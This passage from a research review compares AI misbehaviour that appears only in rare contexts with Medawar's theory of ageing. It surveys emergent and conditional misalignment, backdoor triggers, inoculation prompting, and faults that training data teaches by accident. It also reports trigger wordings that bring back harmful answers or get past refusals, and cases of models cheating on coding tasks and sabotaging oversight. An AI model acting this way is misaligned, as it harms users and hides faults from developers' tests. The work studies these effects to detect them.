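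The search covered only one model, one dataset and LoRA training, and changing the learning rate is a mild way to look for a different solution. Zhang and colleagues also cite *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026), which found the general solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. The well-confined backdoors prove that narrow solutions exist, but training seems not to produce them unless the data or the method favours them. This agrees with the argument that learning favours one simple tendency over a rule with exceptions.

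### Low and uneven rates

The referees who doubted the persona explanation pointed out that misaligned answers were a minority. On a further 48 questions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. Betley and his co-authors replied in the *Peer Review File* that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates, and that urging a user to commit suicide is serious even if it happens a few times in a hundred. They also cited results from Chua and colleagues, who trained two models on subtly harmful data from several fields:

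| Training data | Misaligned answers, GPT-4.1 | Misaligned answers, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 48% | 18% |
| Legal advice | 40% | 5% |
| Security advice | 51% | 14% |

A low rate matters little for selection, because a test of 100 answers would usually reveal a fault that occurs 3% of the time. Differences between models matter more, because a developer cannot assume that the coupling measured in one model will hold in the next. The type of harm also matters. When OpenAI's researchers trained models to cheat on realistic coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

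Rates also vary between questions within the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that the average harmlessness score could be 73 on one question and 99 on another. They could predict between 20% and 50% of this variation from the model's activations before the harmful training began. The activations for a test question also tended to shift in the same way as those for the training questions if the two had been similar beforehand.

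Further evidence comes from a study by Li and colleagues, which Costa and Vicente cite. The distance between a question and the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicted whether the model would answer it harmfully afterwards. Instructing a model to play an evil persona produced a different pattern, which counts against the idea that harmful training simply activates a general evil character. If similarity governs how harmful behaviour spreads, coupling should be strong between closely related subjects and weak between distant ones, which fits what Zhao and colleagues found with opening instructions.

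### What the judges count

All these rates depend on a judge, usually another language model, and judges differ in which answers they rate as harmful. Mukherjee and colleagues compared their method with the one Betley's team had used, on 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs. Their method rated 25.4% of the answers unsafe, while the older one rated only 4.3% misaligned. In nearly all the disagreements, only the newer method had flagged the answer.

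Their instructions to the judge explain much of the gap. An answer could count as unsafe if it reassured the user too readily or left out a necessary warning, whereas the older method counted only answers with a very low alignment score. Much of what spread between domains may therefore have been a careless way of giving advice, which is much milder than a wish to enslave humanity. The slope stayed between about 0.56 and 0.70 when the judge changed, but the amount of harm was much lower by the older method. The difference in unsafe answers about home repairs between models trained on good and bad medical advice was 34 to 96 percentage points by the researchers' own standard, and at most 10 points by the older one.

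Betley's team checked their judge against a model instructed to be evil or helpful, and read samples of the answers themselves. They acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes. Their more extreme examples hardly need a judge, but the measured size of the coupling depends on the judge's scores.

### Damage instead of a new character

Costa and Vicente offer a rival explanation, although they think both may be partly true. Harmful training may damage a model's ability to tell characters apart and keep them consistent, which they call persona-model collapse. To test this, they had four models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora. They tested three versions of each model: the original, one trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code.

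Fine-tuning on code made GPT-4o's answers more extreme, especially when the code was insecure. It chose the highest or lowest rating 19% of the time originally, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Answers also became less stable when the researchers repeated a question to the same character. Measured stability fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. None of the models showed a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, so they had not simply become less able.

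Another comparison is evidence against the idea that training on insecure code simply switches a model to a worse character. The original models rated care and fairness low when playing toxic characters, but the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when answering as themselves. In one Qwen model, the activations for different characters varied along fewer independent directions after training on insecure code. In the last layer, the reduction was 7 percentage points greater than after training on secure code, but it was much smaller on average across all the layers, and the comparison rests on one training run of each kind.

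Both explanations predict that narrow harmful training will affect everyday behaviour, but they differ on what a small fault would do in a healthy model. If training shifts a shared persona, a small fault should cause a small change of the same kind in other situations. If training damages shared machinery, thousands of harmful examples may cause widespread trouble while a single small fault causes none. These experiments would then overestimate the coupling for the faults that Medawar's logic concerns.

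### From common domains to rare ones

In these experiments, harmful behaviour spreads from one everyday subject to another, such as medicine, cooking and home repairs. Questions about these subjects all call for the same sort of reply, a few sentences of advice to one person. A model that controls a power station or manages its own backups faces a different kind of task, because it acts through software over many steps and its mistakes may be hard to reverse.

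The question about ruling the world is the closest to a rare, high-stakes situation, but the model only has to describe what it would do. Betley and colleagues also tested their models on Machiavelli, a set of social decisions in which a model can gain by breaking ethical norms, and the insecure-code models differed markedly from the controls. The evidence therefore covers choices as well as advice, but only choices made in a text-based test.

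The results about similarity make it risky to extend the line further. Mukherjee and colleagues had to fit a separate line for each pair of domains, and the slopes varied. To predict behaviour in a rare situation, a developer would first need models whose behaviour in that situation was already known.

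## Broad misbehaviour that appears only in some contexts

Backdoor researchers deliberately confine misbehaviour to a trigger by pairing harmful examples with harmless ones, but developers can do much the same by accident. If some harmful data gets into an otherwise good training set, or if a developer retrains a misaligned model on examples of good conduct, the model may behave well except when its input resembles the harmful data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. It bears closely on Medawar's logic because the confinement results from steps developers take anyway.

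### Poisonous fish recipes

For one experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote poisonous recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes, such as baked cod with crushed oleander leaves, and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. Fish or seafood was the only consistent sign that a recipe would be poisonous.

They then asked the eight general questions from the insecure-code study, both in their ordinary form and reworded to mention fish or the sea. GPT-4o trained on 20% poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about guests at a seafood dinner party. These three questions are a selection,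 and none asks for a recipe. The model had learned misconduct broader than poisoning fish dishes, but showed it only when the question mentioned fish or the sea.

The fault was less confined to particular contexts in GPT-4.1. Even with 10% poisonous recipes, the model gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions, so a routine test would probably have caught the fault.

The GPT-4o result is also weaker evidence of confinement than it appears. None of the 300 answers, 100 to each of three questions, were misaligned, but that is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The sea versions of the same questions averaged 4.8%, so coupling could be as high as 0.2.

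### Insecure code diluted with good conduct

Dubiński and colleagues next mixed the insecure-code examples with ordinary chats in which GPT-4.1 had answered helpfully. In a separate experiment, they trained models first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 of these chats, as a developer might do to correct misalignment they had noticed. They asked the eight questions both without an opening instruction (text a developer places before the conversation) and with one that told the model to fill in a template and answer as a Python string.

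The table gives their results for GPT-4o. The first row comes from the original insecure-code study, which used different coding cues, so the comparison is only rough. The coupling estimates use the same method as those for the backdoored models.

| Training | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, with coding cue | Estimated coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | 0.31 |
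| 90% insecure code, 10% chats | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 0.02 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chats | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 0.02 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chats | about 0.04% | 0.41% | about 0.1 |

Mixing chats into the training data nearly eliminated misalignment on ordinary questions, even when chats made up only a tenth of the data. It had much less effect under the coding instruction, where cutting insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data hardly changed the rate of misalignment. GPT-4.1 behaved similarly: at most 2.1% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 31.2% under the coding instruction when insecure code made up 20% of the data.

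Averaging across questions hides some odd results on individual ones. When a user offered to grant the model one wish, GPT-4o's misalignment under the coding instruction was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and lower at a larger share. The researchers checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the pattern does not seem to be due to chance.

The cue did not need to match the training data exactly. A note that the user was a professional Python programmer also raised the rate, though less than a code template did. The researchers also trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of chats and bad security advice. The model seemed aligned until they added a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner. A fault like this is confined to a context, but users make that request every day, so any reasonably varied set of tests would include it.

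Retraining on chats worked far better than mixing them in. Under the coding instruction, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, or about ten in 2,400, compared with perhaps one without the instruction. The coupling estimate in the last row therefore rests on very few misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues emphasize that the fault survived, as it also did in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. But the rate under the coding instruction was presumably around 25% or higher before the retraining, judging by the mixture with 90% insecure code, so chats that looked nothing like the coding template removed nearly all of the misalignment.

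This partly answers the question of whether correcting a model's conduct in one domain also improves it in others, which the experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues left open. Here it did, by a large factor. Mixing probably worked less well because the insecure code was still in the training data and kept reinforcing misconduct in its own context.

### Harm that somebody asked for

In the original insecure-code study, models did not become broadly misaligned when users in the training data asked for the flawed code, for instance to teach a class. Dubiński and colleagues retested such models with questions worded to resemble those requests. The wording mentioned a class and stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Seven GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers an average of 7.1% of the time with this wording, but almost never without it. For GPT-4o, the rate with the wording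 was only 0.3%.

Developers use the same effect deliberately in inoculation prompting. During training they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and they remove it when the model is deployed. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that a fitting instruction already moves the model most of the way towards the behaviour in the data, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. They add that the model might learn to show the behaviour only when a trigger is present. According to Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic has used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

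Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code under the evil-assistant instruction. The models behaved well with no opening instruction. They became misaligned again when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", and more so when told to speak bluntly and not worry about offending people. Neither instruction had this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

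The researchers also repeated the Hitler backdoor training under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without this inoculation, models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of replies when users asked for the unusual format. With it, seven of ten models did so in at most 1% of replies, though the inoculation failed completely in one. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the Hitler persona back in a substantial share of replies. When told to be funny while roleplaying, some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, although all had the same training.

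A second inoculation instruction, to answer as a well-known person of the 20th century might, produced a much sharper contrast. Models claimed to be Hitler in about 90% of replies with the instruction and never without it. Deleting the word "well-known" brought the rate back to zero.

So the extent of a conditional fault can depend on the wording of one instruction and on random variation between training runs. A developer who has found one model's triggers cannot assume that the next version will have the same ones. More effective inoculation may also create stronger triggers. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani in which the inoculation instructions that best prevented misalignment in ordinary use were also the strongest triggers when he put them back in the prompt.

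### Answers the model wrote itself

Most of these experiments trained a model on another model's answers. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own attempts, which researchers call on-policy data. To test whether this difference matters, Dubiński and colleagues instructed several models to write harmful or wrong answers, then trained each model on either its own answers or another model's. They kept the instruction in place during training and tested the models with the same or similar wording.

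| Model and training data | Misaligned after training on another model's answers | Misaligned after training on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |
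| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice for teaching | 3.3% | 1.3% |

On-policy data helped a great deal in some cases and hardly at all in others. A likely reason it helps is that the model already gives such answers when the instruction asks for them, so training has little left to change. A finer comparison supports this explanation. The researchers collected wrong answers from five models and ranked them by how probable each was to the model being trained. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the instruction 0.2% of the time after training on the most probable group, 8.7% after training on the second least probable, and 7.4% after training on the least probable.

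Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment under the instruction. The rate was 3.1% when DeepSeek-V3.1 learned from another model's wrong answers and the reasoning behind them, compared with 18.4% when it learned from answers written without reasoning. The reasoning tends to mention that the user wants a wrong answer, so the model can learn an innocent motive for giving one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was still only 6.3% when the reasoning was removed from the same answers.

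These results suggest that the mixtures of insecure code and chat exaggerate what happens in reinforcement learning, where the data are on-policy and usually include reasoning. However, none of the experiments used reinforcement learning.

### A general change or a conditional one

Dubiński and colleagues offer a hypothesis about why good data can hide a fault. A model trained on insecure code can reduce its error on those examples by becoming more malicious in general, or by becoming more malicious when it sees signs of a coding task.

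If all the data are insecure code, general malice and malice tied to coding cues both reduce the error, and training tends to produce general malice. If 80% of the data are instead helpful chats, both still reduce the error on the code equally, but only general malice raises the error on the chats. Training therefore counteracts general malice but not the conditional kind.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Each of its six experiments paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as historical background with dangerous advice about extreme sports. The answers showed both traits in 95% of the training examples and only the wanted trait in the other 5%. Standard inoculation puts the same instruction before every example. The researchers instead gave varied harmless instructions to the examples with only the wanted trait,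 and repeated those examples until they made up a quarter of the training.

This reduced the unwanted trait in all six experiments, including under types of harmless instruction that the training had not covered. Changing the instructions accounted for part of the gain, because inoculation that repeated the same examples just as often was less effective. Good behaviour learned in a few contexts had evidently spread to other ordinary ones.

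It did not spread to the inoculation instruction, which still brought out the unwanted trait. To weaken the trait there, Dymkiewicz and colleagues had to replace harmful answers given under that instruction with clean ones. The trait then fell roughly in proportion, so replacing half of them about halved it. Africa and Holmes applied the same method to newer models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. In the tests that could show an effect, restoring the instruction made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned.

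When training lacks clean examples for contrast, misbehaviour tends to spread beyond its intended context. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in a special context, marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice with that word in the opening instruction. Without the word, the model still gave risky advice 21% of the time and averaged 17% on broader tests of misalignment. A comparison model that had not been trained on the documents scored 49% and 41%. The documents therefore helped, but they confined the behaviour much less than contrasting examples usually do. The benefit also did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

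### Which prompts bring the behaviour back

A cue can be unintentional. Riché and Warncke (2026), in the forum post *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, argue that any fixed pattern in the training data can become a condition for what the model learns from it. They trained models with irrelevant opening lines, such as a remark about the rotation of Venus, and found that for some of these lines, leaving the line out at test time partly suppressed the trained behaviour. Models trained on insecure code under the default Qwen instruction showed markedly less emergent misalignment when tested under another bland instruction, "You are a helpful assistant", than when the training and test instructions matched.

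The post informally reports on seven set-ups, using weaker models and one training run per result. In one set-up, the irrelevant lines made the traits spread more. Riché and Warncke acknowledge that they don't know how much of inoculation's success comes from this effect. Still, they seem right to warn that a fault may look smaller than it is when the test differs from the training in some trivial way.

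Even an instruction to seek the truth can act as a trigger, which raises the question of what triggers have in common with the training. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for the answer in the models' hidden states. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, on five sets of bad advice under the evil-assistant instruction. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without an opening instruction and 48.1% of the time with the evil-assistant instruction, so coupling was about 0.025. They then ranked a range of other instructions by how much misalignment each brought back.

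For every instruction they recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer, and compared them with the average activations on the training examples. Their measure was

similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ),

where h(q, t) is the list of activations for question q under instruction t, and μ is the average list from training. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

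In the smaller model, the ranking by similarity of activations correlated at 0.89 with the ranking by misalignment, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the instructions. In the larger model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.51. The gap was wider in a second experiment, where the suppressed behaviour was writing in capital letters. Similarity of activations gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity of text gave slightly negative ones.

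An instruction therefore seems to work as a trigger, whatever its wording, when it puts the model into a state like the one it was in during the harmful training. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues, who found that behaviour stayed more confined when the training instruction had moved the model further from its default state. But Kwon and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the behaviour changed, so the link may not be causal. They also reported the correlation from the layer where it was highest, which probably overstates the link.

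If the finding holds up, it would help a developer who knows what the harmful data were check which everyday prompts resemble them. It is less useful for a fault of unknown origin, because the method needs the training examples, or at least the inoculation instruction, to compare prompts against.

### Selection that reduces coupling

Like the personas behind planted triggers, the misbehaviour in these experiments covers many subjects but appears in few contexts. Selection on ordinary conduct acts only on how often the misbehaviour appears in ordinary situations, and it can change the coupling between a fault's everyday effects and its rare ones. This complicates the argument that a shared character protects against Medawar's kind of fault, because that argument assumes the coupling is fixed, so that selecting against the everyday effects also removes the rare ones. Training GPT-4o on insecure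 code alone produced a coupling of about 0.3, and adding good conduct in ordinary situations reduced it to below 0.02. Everyday harm fell by a factor of at least 50, while harm in coding contexts fell by a factor of about three.

In Medawar's basic theory, a mutation is confined to late life from the start, and selection never acts on it. Here the fault starts out broad, and selection removes the part exposed to it. That is closer to his idea of postponement, in which selection delays a gene's harm, perhaps because the gene is also useful. In the mixtures, malice in coding contexts was useful only in that it reduced the training error on the insecure code. When that code was no longer in the data, further training removed most of the fault instead of confining it to some contexts.

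This kind of selection should stop working before coupling reaches zero. Suppose a developer tests each version on 3,000 ordinary questions and retrains it whenever a test finds a misaligned answer. Once the rate of misaligned answers falls much below 0.1%, most tests will find none. If the fault still appears in 22% of answers in its own context, coupling at the 0.1% rate is about 0.005. In the earlier worked example, natural selection would act about 50 times as strongly on such a fault as on one with no coupling. But the developer can select only on what the tests detect, so the fault has become neutral under the developer's selection. It may not stay neutral in public use, because a rate of 0.1% would produce many misaligned answers for users to report.

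### Cues from the data and real emergencies

All these models came from small, artificial fine-tuning runs, in which a tenth or more of the data was often harmful in the same way. Developers try to filter out such data, and what remains is probably rarer and more varied. Dubiński and colleagues argue that the mechanism should still operate, because real training sets combine material from many sources and good examples will dilute any bad ones. They found some conditional misalignment with 5% insecure code, but they did not test the far smaller shares expected after careful filtering.

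The triggers are a more basic difficulty for the analogy with ageing. The fault appears when the context resembles the bad training data, for example in mentioning fish, containing Python strings or wording an instruction the same way. Medawar's logic is most worrying for situations that are rare and dangerous, like an assistant gaining sole control of the backups, but these experiments give no evidence that danger or rarity acts as a trigger. A fault learned from bad recipes would matter in an emergency only if the emergency resembled the training data, for instance by involving fish.

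However, some dangerous situations share features with plausible sources of bad data. A model that acts through software writes code and runs commands, so its work may look much more like a flawed coding exercise than like a chat. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models in a realistic reinforcement-learning set-up learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of multi-step tasks with tools.

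## Where untested, situation-specific behaviour comes from in ordinary training

Most of the conditional faults described so far came from harmful data that researchers added on purpose. For Medawar's logic to apply, faults must arise without anyone planting them. Ordinary training produces some, though most known cases are mild and many have common triggers.

### Cues that datasets teach by accident

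After the first stage of training, developers fine-tune a model on a collection of datasets, each meant to teach one thing, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model also learns whatever else the examples in a dataset have in common. If the requests in a coding dataset happen to use formal language, the model may learn to answer formal language with code.

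Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 has a fault of this kind. Asked whether 5+8=13, it replies that this is incorrect and the correct answer is 13. The researchers tested a similar sum in dozens of wordings, 20 times each. Haiku wrongly answered no every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". About 15 wordings never produced the error, so their average error rate is probably below 1%. The coupling, or the ratio of that rate to the rate for wordings that always produced the error, is then less than about 0.01. This is lower than researchers measured in most of the backdoors they planted deliberately.

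### A search for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues looked for such faults with a search program called SURF. The user describes a kind of failure, such as contradicting someone who is right. SURF then picks up to five features from a long list ("the query is in Russian", for example), and a language model writes a prompt with all of them. The model under test answers, and a judge model scores how badly the answer fails, from 0 to 100.

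Each round uses about 360 prompts. SURF keeps the highest-scoring ones and weights each feature by the total score of the kept prompts that contain it, so the next round draws more often on features that have already appeared in high-scoring prompts. The scores usually level off within 5 to 15 rounds. The team ran about 15 searches in parallel because each tends to settle on a different group of features.

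The table gives the share of each search's 75 final prompts that produced the failure. These shares come from targeted searches, so they are not failure rates in normal use.

| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% |
| Analysis that ignores the user's needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% |
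| Unneeded mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% |
| False contradiction | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% |

A figure of 100% means the search filled its list with harmless requests that the model refused, but the model might still refuse very few harmless requests overall. A low figure is also hard to interpret, since the fault could be rare or the search could have missed it.

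Most of the failures did not depend on the exact prompt. The researchers made 20 variations of each of the 45 worst prompts from nine of the searches and sampled 100 answers to each variation. Except in the mathematics search, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, only slightly lower than for the original prompts.

Adding the long instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models made the failures much rarer and harder to reproduce. Faults found in a model without these instructions may therefore rarely affect people who use Anthropic's own app. But a developer who tests only with the standard instructions could miss faults that appear when another company's software omits those instructions.

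### From the failure back to the data

Commercial developers do not release their training data, so Murray and colleagues traced the causes of bad answers in Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the research institute Ai2 fine-tuned on about 940,000 published examples. Their second program, TURF, takes the unwanted feature of a bad answer, finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers that most resemble it, and counts which features the corresponding questions share. For an answer that contained unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 matches were for questions in formal, elaborate language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

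Some faults came from small groups of examples, each less than 0.03% of the training data. One group of 220 examples teaches Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it, but it sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models too. Another group of about 250 corrects false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. From these, Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Souly and colleagues also needed about 250 documents to plant a backdoor, but in a different stage of training, so the similar number may be a coincidence.

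To test whether these examples were the cause, the researchers retrained the model with different amounts of them. The false rejections became less common when the researchers removed examples of rejecting false claims or added examples of accepting true ones. Tülu 3 still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so it kept the behaviour that the data was meant to teach.

The 250 examples belong to a dataset of about 11,000 that trains the model to push back against users in general. Leaving out the rest of that dataset also made false rejections less common. The fault was therefore partly a habit tied to one form of question and partly a broader tendency to contradict people. A developer might notice the broader tendency in other situations.

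Cues on rare subjects are the most relevant to Medawar's argument. Several training examples are refusals to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and Tülu 3 learned to refuse a range of harmless questions about that phone. A general test would probably never mention the phone. The harm in this case is trivial, but a model could learn a cue that causes serious harm in the same way.

### A word limit that weakens refusals

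A more serious case comes from OLMo 2, another open model family from Ai2. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied what changed during direct preference optimization (DPO), one stage of its training. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and trains the model to make the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Ai2 had built 378,341 pairs by sampling answers from 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them.

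Before DPO, the model almost always refused harmful requests. Afterwards it still refused them on their own, but it often complied if the user added a harmless instruction about format, such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 such prompts, with 100 answers to each, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 25% of the time. Some of the requests are mild, such as one for something hurtful to say when yelling at one's parents.

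Xiao and Aranguri found the fault without knowing what to look for. For a sample of real user prompts, they compared the model's answers before and after DPO and recorded how the activations for the two answers differed. They did the same for the accepted and rejected answers in a sample of training pairs. They then clustered the prompts and pairs by the direction of these differences and read the clusters. Most were harmless, such as one for bold headings. But one grouped harmful requests that included detailed instructions with training pairs in which GPT-4o had preferred a harmful answer to a refusal.

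They then ranked all the pairs by how closely they matched the fault, changed the data, and repeated the DPO stage from its starting point:

| Change to the training pairs | Harmful answers when a format instruction is present |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs at random | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 2.9% |
| Swap accepted and rejected answers in 30,000 random pairs | 5.0% |
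| Swap them in the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 1.7% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from four over-represented models | 1.2% |

Removing the highest-ranked pairs reduced the fault by 63% and did not measurably weaken the model's mathematics or its ability to follow instructions. Swapping them reduced it by 78%, but swapping random pairs also reduced it by about a third, so the ranking does not explain the whole reduction. Swapping also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by a few points. The last method reduced the fault most, by 85%, but it removed at least a quarter of the data, and Xiao and Aranguri do not compare it with removing data from four models chosen at random.

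This fault fits only part of Medawar's argument. It is largely confined to one kind of situation, and standard safety tests miss it because they use harmful requests without extra instructions. But that situation is rare only in tests, since people often ask for short answers. If a developer added format instructions to the tests, only about 40 answers would be needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault in the smaller model.

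### What happens to behaviour that later training leaves alone

A disposition can also change after the model has learned it. Later training that never exercises it might leave it unchanged, shift it at random, or shift it along with the behaviour being trained. Refusal is the best-studied case. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens a model's refusals, and several groups have since investigated why.

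Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned versions they had first given 10,000 extra examples of refusal. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests. Full fine-tuning, unlike LoRA, changes all the weights.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, full fine-tuning | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
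|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama with extra refusal training | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen with extra refusal training | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

Training on a hundred harmless examples was enough to undo most of the refusals when all the weights could change. Llama still complied more than half the time even when the examples were chosen because their effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful training.

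This does not yet show that refusal moves in a particular direction. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request has little room to refuse more, so even random disturbance would look like a loss. Guo and colleagues' measurements inside the model help distinguish a directed change from a random one. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal still rose through the layers, but a signal for compliance now rose earlier and higher. Restoring the original activations in the last layer recovered 97% of the lost preference for refusal. The fine-tuning examples had all rewarded answering, so training plausibly strengthened compliance in general and left the recognition of harm mostly intact.

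*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) suggests that such training does not change every disposition. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on 6,000 correct answers to medical questions. Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, fell by 31. Neither model became detectably more inclined to seek extra resources or access for itself. However, the test used only 35 harmful requests, so it could reliably detect only changes of about 20 points or more, and Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance.

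Several explanations have refusal moving because it shares something with the trained behaviour:

- *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) traces the loss to shared parts of the network. Fine-tuning suppresses components that contribute to false statements, and some of the same components carry information about refusal.
- *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) finds that training on one prompt changes the answers to others roughly in proportion to how similar the model's learning treats them. Teaching a model to refuse toxic requests therefore makes it refuse harmless ones that sound toxic.
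- *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even training which at first avoids the weights that matter for safety will curve towards them. In its theory the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training would multiply the damage by 16.

If the last explanation is right, a check early in fine-tuning could give false reassurance.

Other behaviour changes less predictably. Murray and colleagues followed accidental cues in Tülu 3 through DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. They could not predict which cues would grow stronger and which would weaken, but in general the cues did not disappear. For example, Tülu 3 tends to respond to mathematical typesetting by writing code for a tool it cannot run and then inventing the results. This behaviour survived the final stage even though that stage included training on mathematics, the skill it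 damaged.

How much untrained behaviour changes may depend on how much the model has to learn. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examined models after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Llama and Gemma nearly tripled their accuracy, and the language of their written reasoning drifted. Qwen mostly became more consistent at what it could already do, and its language hardly drifted.

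Training can change how a model behaves without reasoning while leaving its behaviour with reasoning almost unchanged. Kaplan also trained Qwen on mixtures of good and harmful medical advice, none of which included any reasoning. With reasoning switched off, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice made self-interested choices 30 percentage points more often than one trained only on good advice. With reasoning on, the difference was 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero. That implies a coupling of about 0.04, which rose to about 0.24 when the advice was 90% harmful. Kaplan suggests that the training mainly changed how the model answers directly, and that even a short period of reasoning returns it to habits the training had not changed.

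Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. A model with a fault like this could pass every test in the standard configuration, then show the fault when somebody changes a setting, even if the user's request is ordinary.

Developers can try to limit these side effects. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) sets a limit on how far a model's behaviour may move from the original, then looks for the most useful changes within that limit. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tries to keep the internal pattern behind refusal stable during fine-tuning, but refusal is a disposition that developers already know they want to keep. Dispositions that nobody has thought to measure could weaken just as refusal does without any benchmark detecting it.

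### Untested beliefs in a simulated population

Clymer and colleagues showed in a simulation how misalignment can build up when tests cannot detect it. Eicher's population model adds another route, in which selection for tested behaviour carries other behaviour along with it.

Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, each with an alignment score and a true value, and a test question activates some of them. The model's fitness, F, is the average alignment score of the activated beliefs, with strongly activated ones counting for more. A belief that no question activates doesn't affect fitness, so it is neutral under the test in Medawar's sense, although it still counts towards the model's true value.

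The chance that a model becomes a parent of the next generation is proportional to

e^(βF),

where β is the strength of selection. When β is 15, a model whose fitness is 0.1 higher is about 4.5 times as likely to be chosen. When β is 1, it is only about 1.1 times as likely. The child inherits all of its parent's beliefs, and in some versions of the simulation a few of them then change at random. Because beliefs pass on together, one with a poor score can spread in the company of others that score well, as linked genes do.

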